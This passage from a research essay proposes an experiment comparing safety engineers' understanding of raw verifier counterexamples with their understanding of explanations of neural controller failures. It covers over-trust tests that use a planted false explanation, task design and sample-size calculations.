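These tasks are harder than reading a counterexample, because people had to consider every run that a formula permits, whereas a verifier has already found the failing run. For *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues surveyed students and researchers about linear temporal logic, sometimes asking whether a given trace satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, but participants again had more trouble with traces that violated the formula. Training may partly explain the higher accuracy, since these participants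 had studied or used the logic. Even so, a tool should probably show engineers where in the trace the requirement fails, as Beer and colleagues do with red dots.

### Confidence and over-trust

In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

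The Bosch experiment may show the same problem. All 13 engineers agreed that the explanation made them more confident that they understood the inconsistency, but only nine named the right fix. With raw output, six felt confident and four named the right fix. The explanation helped, but it raised confidence more than correctness. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of explainable AI that similarly found people performed very poorly even when they reported more understanding and trust.

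Over-trust means accepting an explanation without checking it as much as the decision requires. It is a particular risk with counterexamples because the failure is real. An engineer who confirms that the car did not brake at 18 m/s may feel they have also confirmed the stated cause. None of the studies above gave anyone a false explanation to see whether they would notice.

None of these studies showed safety engineers an explained counterexample from a neural controller. The case for explaining such counterexamples to engineers therefore relies on studies of other systems, and a direct test would be valuable.

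### A test with neural controllers

The simplest design compares two groups of safety engineers working on the same failures, one given the verifier's raw output and the other an explanation. Participants should have carried out hazard analyses but need no training in formal methods, so they are easier to find than the engineers Bosch needed. Several companies would probably still have to take part. Chiari, Camilli and colleagues (2025) needed only seven interviewees for *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry*, but still recruited across companies including ASML and Philips. Researchers should randomly assign engineers to the groups within each company, so that differences between companies don't distort the comparison.

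Having each engineer use both the explanations and the raw output would take fewer people. But an explanation of one failure could teach engineers what to look for in the next, such as an input that makes no difference, and make the raw output seem clearer than it is.

The raw output should include names and units, for example "closing speed 18 m/s, gap 24 m, lane offset 0.3 m, no braking". If it used X0, X1 and X2 instead, engineers given the explanation might do better just because it labels the numbers. Both groups should also see the requirement and have a simple simulator that shows the controller's decision for any input they enter. Engineers would try other values at work, so without the simulator the test would underestimate what they can learn from raw output.

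The explanation group would see the same information plus sentences from a template. A verifier would check every statement. For the braking failure, the group would see the sentences given earlier and the range of gaps at which the car fails to brake at 16, 18 and 20 m/s. Neither group would see the network's formula, since nobody could read the formula of a realistic network.

Using six failures from different controllers would keep the result from depending on one lucky example. The controllers should have named inputs and be small enough for a verifier to establish the right answers. Useful cases would include a failure with two redundant sensors, a failure in which the controller makes the wrong decision well before the crash, and a failure in which the requirement is wrong. Controllers that use camera images need their own test, because engineers would also have to interpret the images.

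For each failure, the engineers would do one task for each test of intelligibility. In the braking example, the tasks could be:

| Test | Task | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | Describe the failure in a sentence | The car did not brake, although the obstacle was less than two seconds away |
| Why | Describe what is wrong with the controller's behaviour | Above 15 m/s, the faster the car goes, the closer it gets before the controller brakes |
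| When again | Predict the controller's decision in eight new situations that require braking | For example, it fails to brake at 17 m/s and 25 m, but brakes at 19 m/s and 10 m |
| What to change | Choose one of four changes | Add an override that enforces the two-second rule above 15 m/s |

The engineers can't copy the answers to the last three tasks from the explanation. In the prediction task, all the speeds differ from those in the explanation, and the simulator is off. The controller should fail in four of the eight situations, so someone who always predicts failure, or never does, gets only half right. Engineers would pass with at least seven correct predictions, which someone guessing at random would do 3.5% of the time. Hurley and colleagues argue that validating a system requires being able to predict its behaviour.

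The wrong choices in the last task should be plausible. For the braking controller, they could be keeping the car closer to the middle of the lane, retraining the network only on the reported point, or braking at every speed above 15 m/s. A verifier can check whether a change removes the violations, but the change can have side effects that the requirement doesn't cover, so several experienced safety engineers should agree on the best choice beforehand. Two people who don't know which group an answer came from would mark the written answers.

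Each engineer could earn 24 marks, four for each of the six failures. The researchers should also record the time taken and ask for a confidence rating with every answer. An explanation that raises confidence by 30 points but scores by only 10 may do harm in practice.

### Adding a wrong explanation

A seventh failure would test for over-trust. The explanation group would get a plausible but false explanation that is easy to check. In the braking example, it could be "The car did not brake because it was 0.3 m from the middle of the lane." Anyone who sets that offset to zero in the simulator will see that the car still doesn't brake. The actual test should use a controller the engineers haven't seen, since by then they would know the braking controller's real fault.

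The raw-output group would work on the same failure without an explanation, and some of these engineers may suspect the wrong input on their own. If 10% of this group blames that input, compared with 50% of the explanation group, the false explanation probably misled about 40% of its readers. The simulator's log would record who checked the claim. Engineers who never checked may need a prompt to do so, while those who checked and still believed it may need a clearer way to compare the two runs.

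The failure with the false explanation should come last, because engineers who discover the error may distrust the other explanations. The researchers should tell everyone at the start that any of the material may contain mistakes, since without that warning it would be reasonable to accept the false explanation. They should reveal the error afterwards.

A planted false cause is a fairly easy test if one simulation can disprove it. A harder test would exaggerate a true finding, for example by claiming that the car never brakes above 15 m/s. Engineers would have to think of a case such as 16 m/s and 20 m to notice the mistake. If most of them fail the easier test, the harder one is unnecessary.

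### How many engineers the test needs

The Bosch results provide a first estimate. Suppose that 4 out of 13 engineers (31%) name the right fix with raw output and 9 out of 13 (69%) with the explanation. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²
= 7.84 · 0.426 / 0.148 ≈ 23 engineers.

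This is probably too few participants, because practice may have inflated the difference at Bosch. If the true shares were 40% and 65%, each group would need 59 participants.

Comparing average scores over all 24 marks takes fewer people than comparing a single right-or-wrong answer. The formula is then

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the engineers' scores and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. In the groups tested by Hurley and colleagues, σ was between 13 and 16 percentage points, but each person answered only ten questions, and luck alone would produce about 15 points. It was 20 points in the experiment by Siu and colleagues, where each person answered 30 questions and luck would produce only about 9. Most of that spread therefore came from real differences between people, which makes 20 the safer assumption.

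| Engineers per group | Δ = 10 points | Δ = 15 points | Δ = 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 15 points | 36 | 16 | 9 |
| σ = 20 points | 63 | 28 | 16 |

A difference of 15 points means between three and four more correct answers out of 24, which seems large enough to justify the work of producing explanations. Each group then needs 28 engineers. Some will drop out or give up, so recruiting 32 per group, or 64 in total, would be sensible. At 90 minutes each, the test would take 96 hours of engineers' time.

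Groups of 28 are also large enough for the over-trust test if the false explanation raises the share of engineers who blame the wrong input from 10% to 50%, since detecting that rise takes 17 per group. Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% would take 59 per group, so the test could miss a smaller but still worrying effect.

A pilot with a few engineers should come before the main test. Kaleeswaran and colleagues piloted their tasks with five engineers at Bosch to adjust the difficulty. Here, a pilot could identify tasks that everyone or nobody solves, and it would show whether 90 minutes is realistic. If only 40 engineers are available, the main test could still detect a difference of about 18 points, but a non-significant result would not rule out a smaller benefit from the explanation.
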